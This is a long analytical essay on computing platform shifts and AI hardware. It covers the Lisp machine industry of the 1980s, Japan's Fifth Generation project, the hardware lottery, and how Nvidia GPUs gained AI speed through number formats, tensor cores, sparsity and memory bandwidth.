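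Thompson had forecast that there might be no new shift, but by January 2023 he was calling AI "a new epoch in technology" in Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five*. His earlier argument was about when and where people could use a computer, while AI changed what computers could do. Such an argument can be right that one kind of progress has reached its limit and still miss a shift that comes from another kind.

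His argument has worked better for devices. Most people use AI on phones and PCs. Even AI companies like OpenAI and Amazon are building smartphones, according to *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be Your Smartphone* (Webster, 2026). In June, Thompson (2026) judged in *The iPhone's Last Stand* that Apple's assistant Siri was behind the best AI but good enough for most consumers.

It is less clear whether the dominant companies will stay dominant. Battelle's *The Web As Platform* reports that Google added a chatbot called AI Mode to its search engine and that more than a billion people soon used it. Evans gives a lower figure for ChatGPT, 900 million weekly users in May 2026. Thompson has argued that established companies can hardly respond to a disruptive innovation, so a successful response suggests that the innovation is not disruptive (*How disruptive is AI really going to be?*). By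 this test, AI has not disrupted Google so far.

However, two new companies have become large enough to compete. When Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, Thompson called its core business very profitable, though he warned that competition might eliminate the profits. Microsoft built its Copilot Cowork product on Anthropic's Claude, according to daily.dev's *Agents Over Bubbles*. In Thompson's comparison, newcomers never gained this kind of position against the big carmakers.

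### AI as the next platform

Evans treats generative AI as the latest in a series of shifts, from mainframes to PCs, the web and then smartphones. He stresses that each shift was unclear at the start. AOL and Yahoo seemed central to the early internet, and Nokia to the mobile internet, before other companies took over. AI's supporters say that this shift is totally different, and Evans replies that people said the same of every earlier shift.

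His provisional view is that AI models will resemble mobile phone networks, which are a trillion-dollar industry but left most of the new products and profits to other companies. He argues that companies will find it hard to charge high prices for AI models, because the leading ones are about equally good for most everyday purposes and none becomes more useful as more people use it. He also thinks chat is a poor interface for many tasks, so people will need applications designed for particular jobs. The AI companies cannot build all of those themselves, so he expects other companies to do much of the innovation.

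The usage figures support his view that the shift is still early. Only 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, and at least 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of fewer than three a day. In Dixon's terms, AI has the user numbers of a growth phase, but most people do not yet rely on it the way they rely on their phones.

Thompson (2026) now expects a bigger change in how people use computers. In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, published in September, he argues that people will instruct agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, and the agents will operate the computers. Developers would then have little reason to build one fixed interface for everybody. He also rejects the comparison with phone networks. According to daily.dev's summary of his argument, agents depend on close integration between a model and the software around it, so a customer cannot simply swap in a cheaper model.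 Anthropic and OpenAI could then keep more of the profits than Evans expects.

Earlier the same month, Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, argued that AI will add applications instead of eliminating them. Even when AI can write a program in minutes, someone first has to notice the problem and work out what the program should do, and most people do not think about how software could change their work. In a large company, a new process may also affect hundreds of people in five departments, and the company needs security, maintenance and someone to hold accountable.

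Evans's argument is convincing for tasks that many people have to do in the same way. It is weaker for an individual's one-off tasks, because an agent can do them without anyone designing a tool first. Both kinds of work are common, so agents could replace many personal apps while companies keep buying software.

The earlier platforms may be the wrong comparison for AI. Evans and Torenberg (2025) ask in *AI Eats the World* whether AI is another platform shift or closer in scale to electricity or to computing itself. If it is closer to electricity or computing, the interval between PCs and smartphones is little help in predicting how long AI will take to spread or what might replace it.

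### Whether AI is a computer class in Bell's sense

AI meets several of Bell's conditions. People can use it in ordinary language, which is a new interface. Developers can train a model on examples instead of describing every step of a task, which is a new way of programming. A new industry has also formed around it. AI fits less well on price, because a new class should start with a smaller and cheaper computer.

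The largest AI computers have instead become far more expensive. Bell expected the most expensive machines of 2010 to cost around $100 million and to sell in the tens. Evans puts the cost of AI data centres at about $20 billion per gigawatt of power, so a one-gigawatt site costs about 200 times Bell's figure. Bell counted a cluster of processors in a single facility as one computer, which places AI data centres on the supercomputer path. He wrote that only customers' budgets limited the size of such a cluster. Budgets have not been much of a limit yet, since Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

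For users, by contrast, AI is very cheap. Most people pay nothing for ChatGPT and use it on a device they already own. But Bell defined classes by the price of the computer, not the price per user, so this alone does not make AI a new class. He did predict that small devices with access to supercomputers would take over much of what people did on PCs. AI so far looks like what Dixon and Evans call a platform shift, in which new software connects two existing classes, the phone and the supercomputer.

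A new class of cheap AI computers could still follow. The Next Platform says that Bell's law, unlike Moore's, cannot run out because it concerns whole systems and not transistors. Bell's own paper contradicts this, since it names rising transistor density as the main reason that classes form and die. If a price falls by a fraction *d* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*T*₁₀ = ln 10 / −ln(1 − *d*)

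TSMC's price per transistor fell by about 14% a year up to 2011, a rate at which a tenfold fall takes about 15 years. At the later rate of less than 4% a year, it takes at least 56 years. Cheaper transistors alone would no longer produce a new class of computer every decade.

AI chips have improved faster than this because designers also changed the chips' design and the precision of their arithmetic. At Epoch AI's rate of 32% more computation per dollar each year, a tenfold gain takes 8.3 years, which is fast enough for Bell's law. Companies have so far used the gain mainly to build larger systems. If some used it to build cheaper ones, and the rate held, a machine that matches a $100,000 AI server from 2026 would cost $10,000 around 2035 and $1,000 around 2043. More efficient models would make those dates earlier.

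## Lisp machines and the first AI hardware industry

In the 1980s, several companies sold Lisp machines, which were computers designed for AI. Their processors were built around Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Sales reached about $200 million in 1986 and then collapsed, and by 1993 the two start-ups that had founded the industry were bankrupt. Bell's rule that "generality always wins" held here, although faster general-purpose chips were only one cause of the collapse.

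### Why Lisp ran badly on ordinary computers

John McCarthy designed Lisp in the late 1950s for programs that work mainly with symbols, such as words and logical rules, rather than numbers. A Lisp program stores nearly everything as lists, including its own instructions, so one program can write or change another. Lists can grow while the program runs, and a variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next. These features suit researchers who do not know in advance what their data will look like.

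This freedom makes programs slower. In most languages, the programmer declares the type of each variable, so the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, can pick the right kind of addition before the program runs. In Lisp, each value carries a tag, a few bits that give its type. To add two numbers on an ordinary computer, software has to read and compare their tags, remove them, do the addition and attach a tag to the result. Lisp programs also leave behind lists that they no longer need. The system has to find these lists and free their memory, which is called garbage collection, and programs often paused while it ran.

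Memory was also too small. Researchers at MIT's AI laboratory shared a PDP-10, a DEC computer that handled data in 36-bit words. Each link in a Lisp list has two pointers, one to a value and one to the rest of the list, as Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc*. Both pointers fit in a single word if each has 18 bits, but 18 bits can address only 2^18, or 262,144, words. That is about 1.2 megabytes, too little for a large AI program.

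### What the special hardware did

Symbolics was the largest maker of Lisp machines. One of its engineers, David Moon (1987), described its 3600 family in *Symbolics Architecture*. These machines also had 36-bit words, but an address used 28 of those bits, so they could address about a thousand times as many words as the PDP-10. Up to six of the remaining bits held the tag.

When a 3600 adds two values, one circuit does the addition while another checks the tags, so the check takes no extra time. If the types differ, the machine converts one of them first. Other circuits check that a program does not read past the end of an array. Programmers on ordinary computers often turned off such checks for speed, and a mistake could then produce a wrong answer instead of an error message.

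The last two bits of each word made lists more compact. A list of two elements normally takes four words, because each element needs a pointer to the next. If the elements are next to each other in memory, the two bits can record that, and the list takes only two words.

The hardware also helped with garbage collection. Most temporary objects become useless soon after a program creates them, so Symbolics searched the newest ones first. Moon's *Garbage Collection in a Large Lisp System* describes this method. Whenever a program stored a pointer to a recent object, the hardware marked the part of memory that held the pointer, so the system could search only the marked parts for such pointers.

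### From MIT to Symbolics and its rivals

Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and Jack Holloway started the Lisp machine project at MIT in 1974. They built a second version in 1976, and the laboratory eventually made about 30 machines, according to Phillips (1999), whose thesis *If It Works, It's Not AI* draws on interviews with people in the industry. By 1980 Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Xerox also wanted machines, but MIT did not want to become a manufacturer.

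Members of the laboratory founded two rival companies that year. Greenblatt wanted his company, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), to fund its growth from its own profits. It sold about a dozen machines at $100,000 each in its first year, but had sold only 23 by the end of 1983, all built by hand. Symbolics, led by the laboratory's former administrator Russell Noftsker, took venture capital from the start. It began selling a version of the MIT machine in 1981 and later made between 1,000 and 2,000 units of its 3600 model. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, licensed its design and released its own machine a year later. Xerox sold cheaper Lisp machines, starting at $9,995.

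Phillips gives Symbolics 58% of the $200 million market in 1986, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. For Symbolics that is $116 million, close to the revenue that Graylin and colleagues report:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

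LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Xerox moved its Lisp business into a separate company in 1988 and closed that company a year later. Texas Instruments stopped selling its machines in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. The first sales had come about seven years after the MIT project started, and the market then grew for only about five years.

### Speed against general-purpose workstations

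Moon compared a Symbolics 3640 with ordinary computers on Boyer, a list-processing program from Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of LISP Systems*, the standard set of Lisp tests. The 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as Motorola's 68020 processor after Moon scaled the 68020's result down from 16 to 10 MHz to compare the designs at equal clock speeds. At the 68020's real speed, the 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast. Moon also conceded that ordinary hardware "will always be a couple of years ahead", because its larger market pays for faster development.

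A table from late 1987, GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, includes newer workstations from Sun Microsystems. GigaMos had bought what remained of LMI and was developing a Lisp processor of its own. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Program | Symbolics 3600 | Texas Instruments Explorer II | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak (function calls) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
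| Boyer (lists) | 11.99 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| Triangle (arrays) | 151.7 | 81.0 | 71.8 | 28.1 |

The Sun 4 was 3.5 to 7.5 times as fast as the 3600, whose design was several years older. The comparison favours the Sun because its programs had full type declarations, which let the compiler omit most tag checks.

*Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing* (Ragharan and Galant, 1992) reports the same kind of test, run at NASA without declarations. The Boyer benchmark took 25.5 seconds of processor time on a Symbolics 3675 and 5.9 on a Sun-4. Declarations would have made no difference, because Boyer handles only symbols. On two numerical programs written in Lisp, Whetstone and Linpack, the Symbolics machine was 1.8 and 3 times as fast as the Sun, since every undeclared number needed a type check. But programmers could remove much of that advantage by adding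 declarations, which alone made Linpack four times as fast on a DEC 8800, another ordinary computer. Ragharan and Galant did not mean their timings to rank the machines, and the results depend on the compilers as well as the hardware. Still, both sets of tests show that ordinary workstations had overtaken the 3600 family at processing lists, the job Symbolics had designed it for.

The gap kept growing. *Description of Benchmarks* puts the Symbolics 3600 at about 65 times slower on the Tak benchmark than Sun's Ultra 1, which was roughly twelve years newer, so speed doubled about every two years between the two machines.

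### Why the market collapsed

The best-supported explanation is that general-purpose computers improved faster, and the evidence includes prices as well as the speed tests. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, or 19% a year. Yet in 1988 the 3600 series still cost $36,000 to $125,000, according to Graylin and colleagues, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could also do other work. Noftsker maintained that programmers were ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine, but this was a founder's estimate. Knight told Phillips that by the late 1990s an ordinary DEC computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of the original.

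A second explanation is that demand for expert systems fell. Expert systems were the main commercial use of Lisp machines, and applied rules collected from human experts to tasks such as choosing antibiotics. In 1986 analysts predicted that the whole AI market would be worth $2 billion to $12 billion by 1990, but Phillips puts actual revenues at around $400 million. Companies deployed very few of the expert systems they built. Lisp programs were hard to connect to a company's databases, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. By 1988 the industry analyst Harvey Newquist counted about 7,000 installed Lisp machines and thought there might be even fewer experienced Lisp programmers.

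Some of the lost demand was for Lisp machines, not for expert systems. Symbolics' product sales fell by 45% in two years while its service revenue doubled, which suggests many customers kept their machines but did not buy new ones. Expert-system companies that moved to standard languages early also did better than those that stayed with Lisp. A group that left LMI in 1986 to sell expert systems for factories had annual revenue of $35 million by 1999.

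The effect of cuts in public funding is harder to measure. The military research agency DARPA had funded the MIT laboratory and many of the industry's customers, and Phillips says it began cutting its AI research in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues connect part of Symbolics' decline with the end of "Star Wars", the American programme for shooting down missiles. But that programme continued until 1993, so only its spending on AI can have fallen by 1987. Neither Phillips nor Graylin and colleagues say how many Lisp machines the government paid for, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline the cuts caused.

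Graylin and colleagues mainly blame Symbolics' management for its failure. The company spent twice the industry average on research and development, designed its own monitors and brought out the 3600 about a year late. Until it was too late, it sold its highly regarded software only with its hardware. These mistakes probably hastened its bankruptcy, but they cannot explain why Texas Instruments and Xerox, large companies with other products, also gave up on Lisp machines.

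### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project had public funding for its full ten years, from 1982 to 1992, but its hardware also fell behind. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research institute, ICOT, to run it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The United States responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion.

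ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the central function of future computers. For this, ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. For example, given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can list everyone's grandparents. ICOT's engineers built parallel inference machines, in which many tagged processors worked through such rules at the same time.

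Researchers from abroad evaluated the project in June 1992. Evan Tick (1992), who had worked at ICOT for a year, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers saw the lack of competitive hardware as the main failure. ICOT had tried to overtake ordinary microprocessors, which got faster every year. Its partner companies gained some experience designing processors, but Tick thought they could have learned as much from a more conventional design. He considered its people the project's real success, because ICOT had trained a generation of computer scientists and brought companies and universities together.

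Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project's economic impact so far "probably close to zero" but thought it might become enormous. He praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that the government was paying for basic research and never aimed for commercial success. That argument is a fair defence of the project as a whole but is less convincing for its machines. The large economic impact Bibel thought possible has not come, since today's leading AI models are neural networks that learn from examples.

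### The hardware lottery

Some researchers were already building chips for neural networks around 1990. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) mentions an analogue chip from 1991 and a later design named HipNet-1. Both were promising but short-lived, because each new version needed expensive custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

Hooker uses these chips in a wider argument about the "hardware lottery", which a research idea wins if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. An early loser was Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical computer, which he designed in 1837 but never built, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers had to rediscover several of his ideas a century later.

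Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989 but took about two more decades to make deep networks work well. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does little of this work at once and must fetch the data from memory through a single narrow channel. Progress came when researchers turned to graphics chips. Meanwhile, the languages Lisp and Prolog suited AI based on logical rules, which Hooker thinks helps explain why that approach stayed popular for so long.

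The history of Lisp machines complicates this argument. Rule-based AI had its own languages, its own hardware and government money, and it still lost its market, so suitable hardware was not enough. An idea probably benefits more from suiting chips that millions of people already buy for another purpose, because those chips keep improving whether or not the idea succeeds.

Hooker acknowledges that it is also hard to know how well an idea would have done on different hardware. Neural networks in 1990 lacked large collections of training data as well as fast chips, so better chips alone might not have brought their success forward by much. Capsule networks, a more recent alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, whose makers had optimised them for multiplying tables of numbers. This shows that specialised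 chips make unusual ideas slower to test, but not that capsule networks would have beaten other designs on different hardware.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Hooker agrees that chipmakers adapt to established methods, but expects little help for new ones, because a chip takes two to three years to develop and has to stay useful for more than three years to pay off. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the design behind most current language models. If companies optimise their chips for transformers, alternatives such as diffusion, which generates text by refining a whole passage in steps, may not get a fair test.

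### The AI hardware market then and now

The largest difference from the 1980s is that general-purpose processors now compete less strongly with specialised hardware. In the 1980s, their speed grew by about 50% a year, so a customer who waited five years could buy one 7.6 times as fast and run the same programs on it. Since clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, customers have gained much less by waiting. A later section gives the formula for when general-purpose processors overtake a specialised chip.

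AI hardware also has a far larger market. The $700 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 is more than a thousand times the Lisp machine sales of 1986, even after adjusting for inflation. Symbolics competed against chips that sold to a much bigger market, whereas AI chips now have customers who can pay for the newest manufacturing processes. Hundreds of millions of people also use the AI that runs on these chips, while companies in the 1980s never used most of the expert systems they built.

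The two markets are more alike in depending on a few buyers and on expected future demand. In the 1980s many customers relied on military research money, and today a handful of technology companies account for much of the demand. Few of ChatGPT's users pay, so part of the current spending is a bet on future revenue. AI chips also depend on one family of methods, although GPUs can run many more kinds of program than a Lisp machine could run well. A repeat of 1987 would therefore be more likely to start with disappointing revenue, or with a method that needs different chips, than with ordinary processors catching up.

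## Graphics chips as AI hardware

Chipmakers had been selling graphics chips to gamers for more than a decade when AI researchers adopted them around 2012. Neural networks therefore benefited from a mass market that was already paying for faster chips, which Lisp machines lacked. By Nvidia's figures, the peak speed of its AI chips then rose a thousandfold in ten years, about thirty times the increase that doubling every two years would give. Most of the gain came from changes to arithmetic and chip design that engineers can make only once or a few times. Price-performance, energy efficiency and memory have improved much more slowly.

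### From games to neural networks

A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixels, and a game may recalculate each one 60 times a second. The calculations are nearly the same for every pixel and mostly independent, so a chip can do many of them at once. Nvidia popularised the name GPU in 1999 with its GeForce 256. Early GPUs could do only a fixed list of graphics operations. In the early 2000s designers developed GPUs that could run short programs, and scientists began using them for other work by representing their data as images. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers write for GPUs in an extended version of the C language.

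The breakthrough for AI came in 2012 in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, that they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In a talk published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, recalled that the training took about two weeks, but the AlexNet paper reports five to six days.

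Dally argued in the talk that computing speed was what had been missing, because the main training methods dated from the 1980s and large collections of images had existed since the late 2000s. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this account, and AlexNet also used some newer training techniques. Still, Dally's account fits Hooker's view that neural networks could not succeed until suitable hardware existed.

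At first Nvidia did little to adapt its chips. Its researchers began a deep-learning software project in late 2010, but Dally says that the company designed its 2012 chips for graphics and scientific computing. It added circuits for multiplying matrices, which it calls tensor cores, in 2017. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, and Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, gave these peak speeds:

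| Chip | Year | Process generation | Main change | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 32-bit numbers | 3.94 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 16-bit numbers | 21.2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | tensor cores | 125 |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 8-bit tensor cores | 261 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | sparsity | 1,248 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 8-bit floating point | 4,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 4-bit numbers, two dies | 20,000 |

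Nvidia has released new AI chips every year since 2024, including an improved Blackwell in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. It sells Rubin mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs.

### Why neural networks suit GPUs

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers into another list. To calculate one output, the computer multiplies every input by a weight, a number that the network learned in training, and adds up the results:

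*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so it needs 17 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. No output depends on another output of the same layer, so the chip can work on them all at once. Graphics programs do similar arithmetic when they rotate an object, multiplying the position of each corner by a small table of numbers.

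Processing many inputs together makes the work more efficient. If a computer runs 4,096 inputs through this layer at the same time, it multiplies two square tables, or matrices, with *n* = 4,096 rows each:

operations per number read = 2*n*³ / 2*n*² = *n*

The chip can therefore use each number 4,096 times per memory read, if it can keep the number close to the arithmetic circuits. With a single input, it uses each weight only once.

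GPUs also waste less energy than general-purpose processors. A general-purpose processor has to handle programs with many unpredictable decisions, so it guesses which instruction comes next and throws away the work if the guess is wrong. Dally cites measurements of a phone processor that used 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an instruction whose 16-bit addition took 0.032 picojoules. A GPU doesn't guess this way, and Dally puts the energy for handling one of its instructions at about 30 picojoules.

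### Huang's law

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, is the observation that GPUs have become faster at AI much more quickly than Moore's law would suggest. From the K20X to the H100, peak speed rose 1,000-fold in ten years, so it doubled every year. In his 2023 talk Dally split the gain into four factors:

1,000 = 16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing) × 2 (sparsity)

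Because the factors multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms. Manufacturing's share is

ln 2.5 / ln 1,000 = 0.916 / 6.908 = 13%

In 2024 Dally extended the comparison to the B200, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. The factors he gave multiply to 4,800:

| Source of growth | 2012 to 2022 | Share | 2012 to 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
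| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| All together | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

The 13% is probably too low a figure for what better manufacturing contributed. Dally measured manufacturing by the gain in performance per watt, which leaves out the extra transistors that made room for more arithmetic circuits. A different split of the same thousandfold gain gives a larger share to ordinary improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the H100 at about 30 times its own 32-bit speed when it uses tensor cores and 8-bit numbers. Its 32-bit speed is therefore about 66 trillion operations per second, or 17 times that of the K20X. Sparsity doubles the 8-bit speed again:

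17 (32-bit speed) × 30 (8-bit tensor cores) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 1,000

The factor of 17 accounts for 41% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. It includes the effects of higher power and larger chips as well as better transistors, but not those of lower precision, tensor cores or sparsity. Manufacturing's share is therefore between 13% and 41%, depending on how much credit it gets for making the extra circuits possible.

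By Dally's figures, the B200 also uses about four times as much power as the K20X, because speed increased 5,000-fold in twelve years while energy efficiency increased only 1,250-fold. Power doubled because the B200 has a second die, and about doubled again because each die uses more power.

### Fewer bits per number

The largest factor in Huang's law is the switch from 32-bit numbers to shorter ones. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 such steps, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. The energy figures that Dally uses for a 45 nm process agree with this, at 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of almost 16. Addition gains less, because the energy it needs grows only in proportion to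 the number of bits.

Neural networks can use numbers with few bits because a small error in one weight hardly changes a sum of thousands of products. At four bits, however, a number can take only 16 values, and engineers have to place them carefully. Most weights are close to zero, with a few much larger outliers. If the 16 values cover the whole range, most of them fall where there are hardly any weights. Nvidia's researchers found that it is better to narrow the range and round the outliers to its edge. Dally says that with the best cut-off, four bits are nearly as accurate as six.

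Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 values that four bits can represent fit the group closely. The scale factor takes eight bits, so each number takes up 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits.

Changing number formats cannot provide another factor of 32. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. In the 2026 talk, Dally said designers can go well below four bits, but the next step will be harder than the early ones. One alternative is to space the 16 values of a 4-bit number so that each is a fixed percentage above the last. This reduces the largest rounding error from 13% with ordinary 4-bit floating point to 9%, and makes multiplication easier but addition harder. The improvement is small compared with what the industry gained from moving to 16 bits.

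### Bigger instructions, zeros and second dies

Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction. Dally's 45 nm figures show why this made such a difference. Each instruction costs about 30 picojoules to fetch and prepare, however much arithmetic it contains:

| 16-bit instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Energy in total | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
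| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Sum of four products | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

Energy per operation falls 14-fold from the simplest instruction to the matrix instruction, close to Dally's factor of 12.5. This source of growth is almost exhausted, because the overhead in current GPUs is about 11% and removing it completely would make the chips only about 12% more efficient.

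Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that developers can set them to zero without losing accuracy. If the zeros fall at random, though, finding the remaining weights takes the hardware more work than skipping the zeros saves. Dally worked on this for several years and says many of the methods he published turned out to be bad. The method Nvidia adopted requires developers to set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and then retrain the rest to compensate. The chip stores the remaining two weights and their positions, and does half as many multiplications.

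Sparsity doubles the peak speed only for networks that developers have prepared in this way. For any other network, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations per second instead of 4,000. Keeping one weight in four could double the peak speed again, if networks stayed accurate with so few weights.

The last factor comes from packaging. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, and the B200 joins two dies of that maximum size. Dally said in 2026 that Nvidia had "kind of cheated" by doing this, and that the real gain per chip was about 2,500-fold. Nvidia can join more dies in future, but each one adds cost and power consumption, so price-performance improves little.

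Dally expected in 2024 that better number formats, sparsity and data movement would make hardware another ten times more efficient. That is 3.3 doublings, compared with about twelve doublings in speed since 2012. He also expected a gain of 10 to 100 times from more efficient models, discussed in a later section.

### The memory bottleneck

A chip can reach its peak speed only if it gets data fast enough. Epoch AI studied 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 and found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write per second, doubled about every four years. At these rates, speed rises 20-fold over ten years and bandwidth rises 5.4-fold. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

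It matters most when a language model writes text. A model reads a user's question all at once, so the GPU can use each weight for many tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model works with. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for a single user it has to read every weight again for every token. Take a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights, which occupy 100 gigabytes. A B200 reads 8,000 gigabytes per second and does up to 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

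time to read the weights = 100 / 8,000 s = 12.5 milliseconds

time for the arithmetic = 2 × 10¹¹ / 10¹⁶ s = 0.02 milliseconds

When a GPU serves one user, its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most 80 tokens per second no matter how fast those circuits are. The GPU can serve several hundred users together without reading the weights more often, so AI companies group their requests. But each conversation also has its own stored data, which the GPU cannot share between users, and large groups make everyone wait longer.

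Moving data takes energy as well as time. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the circuit, about 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. Almost all of the energy used in reading goes into sending signals along wires, which have improved far less than transistors as both have shrunk.

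Shorter numbers have eased the memory bandwidth bottleneck. From the H100 to the B200, peak arithmetic speed rose fivefold, but bandwidth rose only 2.4-fold, from 3,400 to 8,000 gigabytes per second. Because a 4-bit number takes half the space of an 8-bit one, the B200 can read 4.7 times as many 4-bit numbers per second as the H100 can read 8-bit numbers, nearly matching the rise in arithmetic speed. If numbers stop getting shorter, bandwidth will have to grow faster than it did up to 2023, or more of the arithmetic circuits will sit idle.

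### Prices and energy use

Buyers care more about cost than about peak speed, and by that measure AI chips have improved at something closer to the pace of Moore's law:

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak AI speed per GPU (Dally) | 2012–2022 | 1.0 years | 1,000-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
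| 32-bit performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2010–2023 | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
| 32-bit speed per chip (Epoch AI) | 2010–2023 | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| 32-bit performance per watt (Epoch AI) | 2010–2023 | 3.0 years | 10-fold |
| Memory capacity (Epoch AI) | 2010–2023 | 4.0 years | 5.7-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (Epoch AI) | 2010–2023 | 4.1 years | 5.4-fold |

The 32-bit rates understate progress for AI, because AI companies switched to numbers with fewer bits during those years. The rates are also uncertain. Large buyers negotiate prices privately, and the doubling time of 2.1 years could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9.

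The newer series avoids the first problem but covers less than four years. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates the average performance bought per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips. The result depends on what companies buy as well as what chipmakers offer. Most of the growth came from the move to Blackwell, so the longer record is a safer guide for forecasts over ten years or more. The 32-bit series in the table implies growth of about 39% a year, and Epoch AI's guide to AI chips gives 32%.

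All these rates are far below the yearly doubling of Huang's law. This is partly because Nvidia charges much more for each chip than it used to, and partly because chips have gained speed by using more silicon and power, which the buyer also pays for.

### What Rubin achieved in November 2026

Tests of whole systems are a better guide than peak speeds. The industry association MLCommons runs the best-known ones, called MLPerf. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the training tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a set level of quality. Nvidia (2026) compared its entries for Rubin in the November round with those for GB300, the improved Blackwell of the year before:

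| Model | Number of GPUs | Rubin's speed per GPU, GB300 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (language) | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language) | 72 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B (language) | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 |

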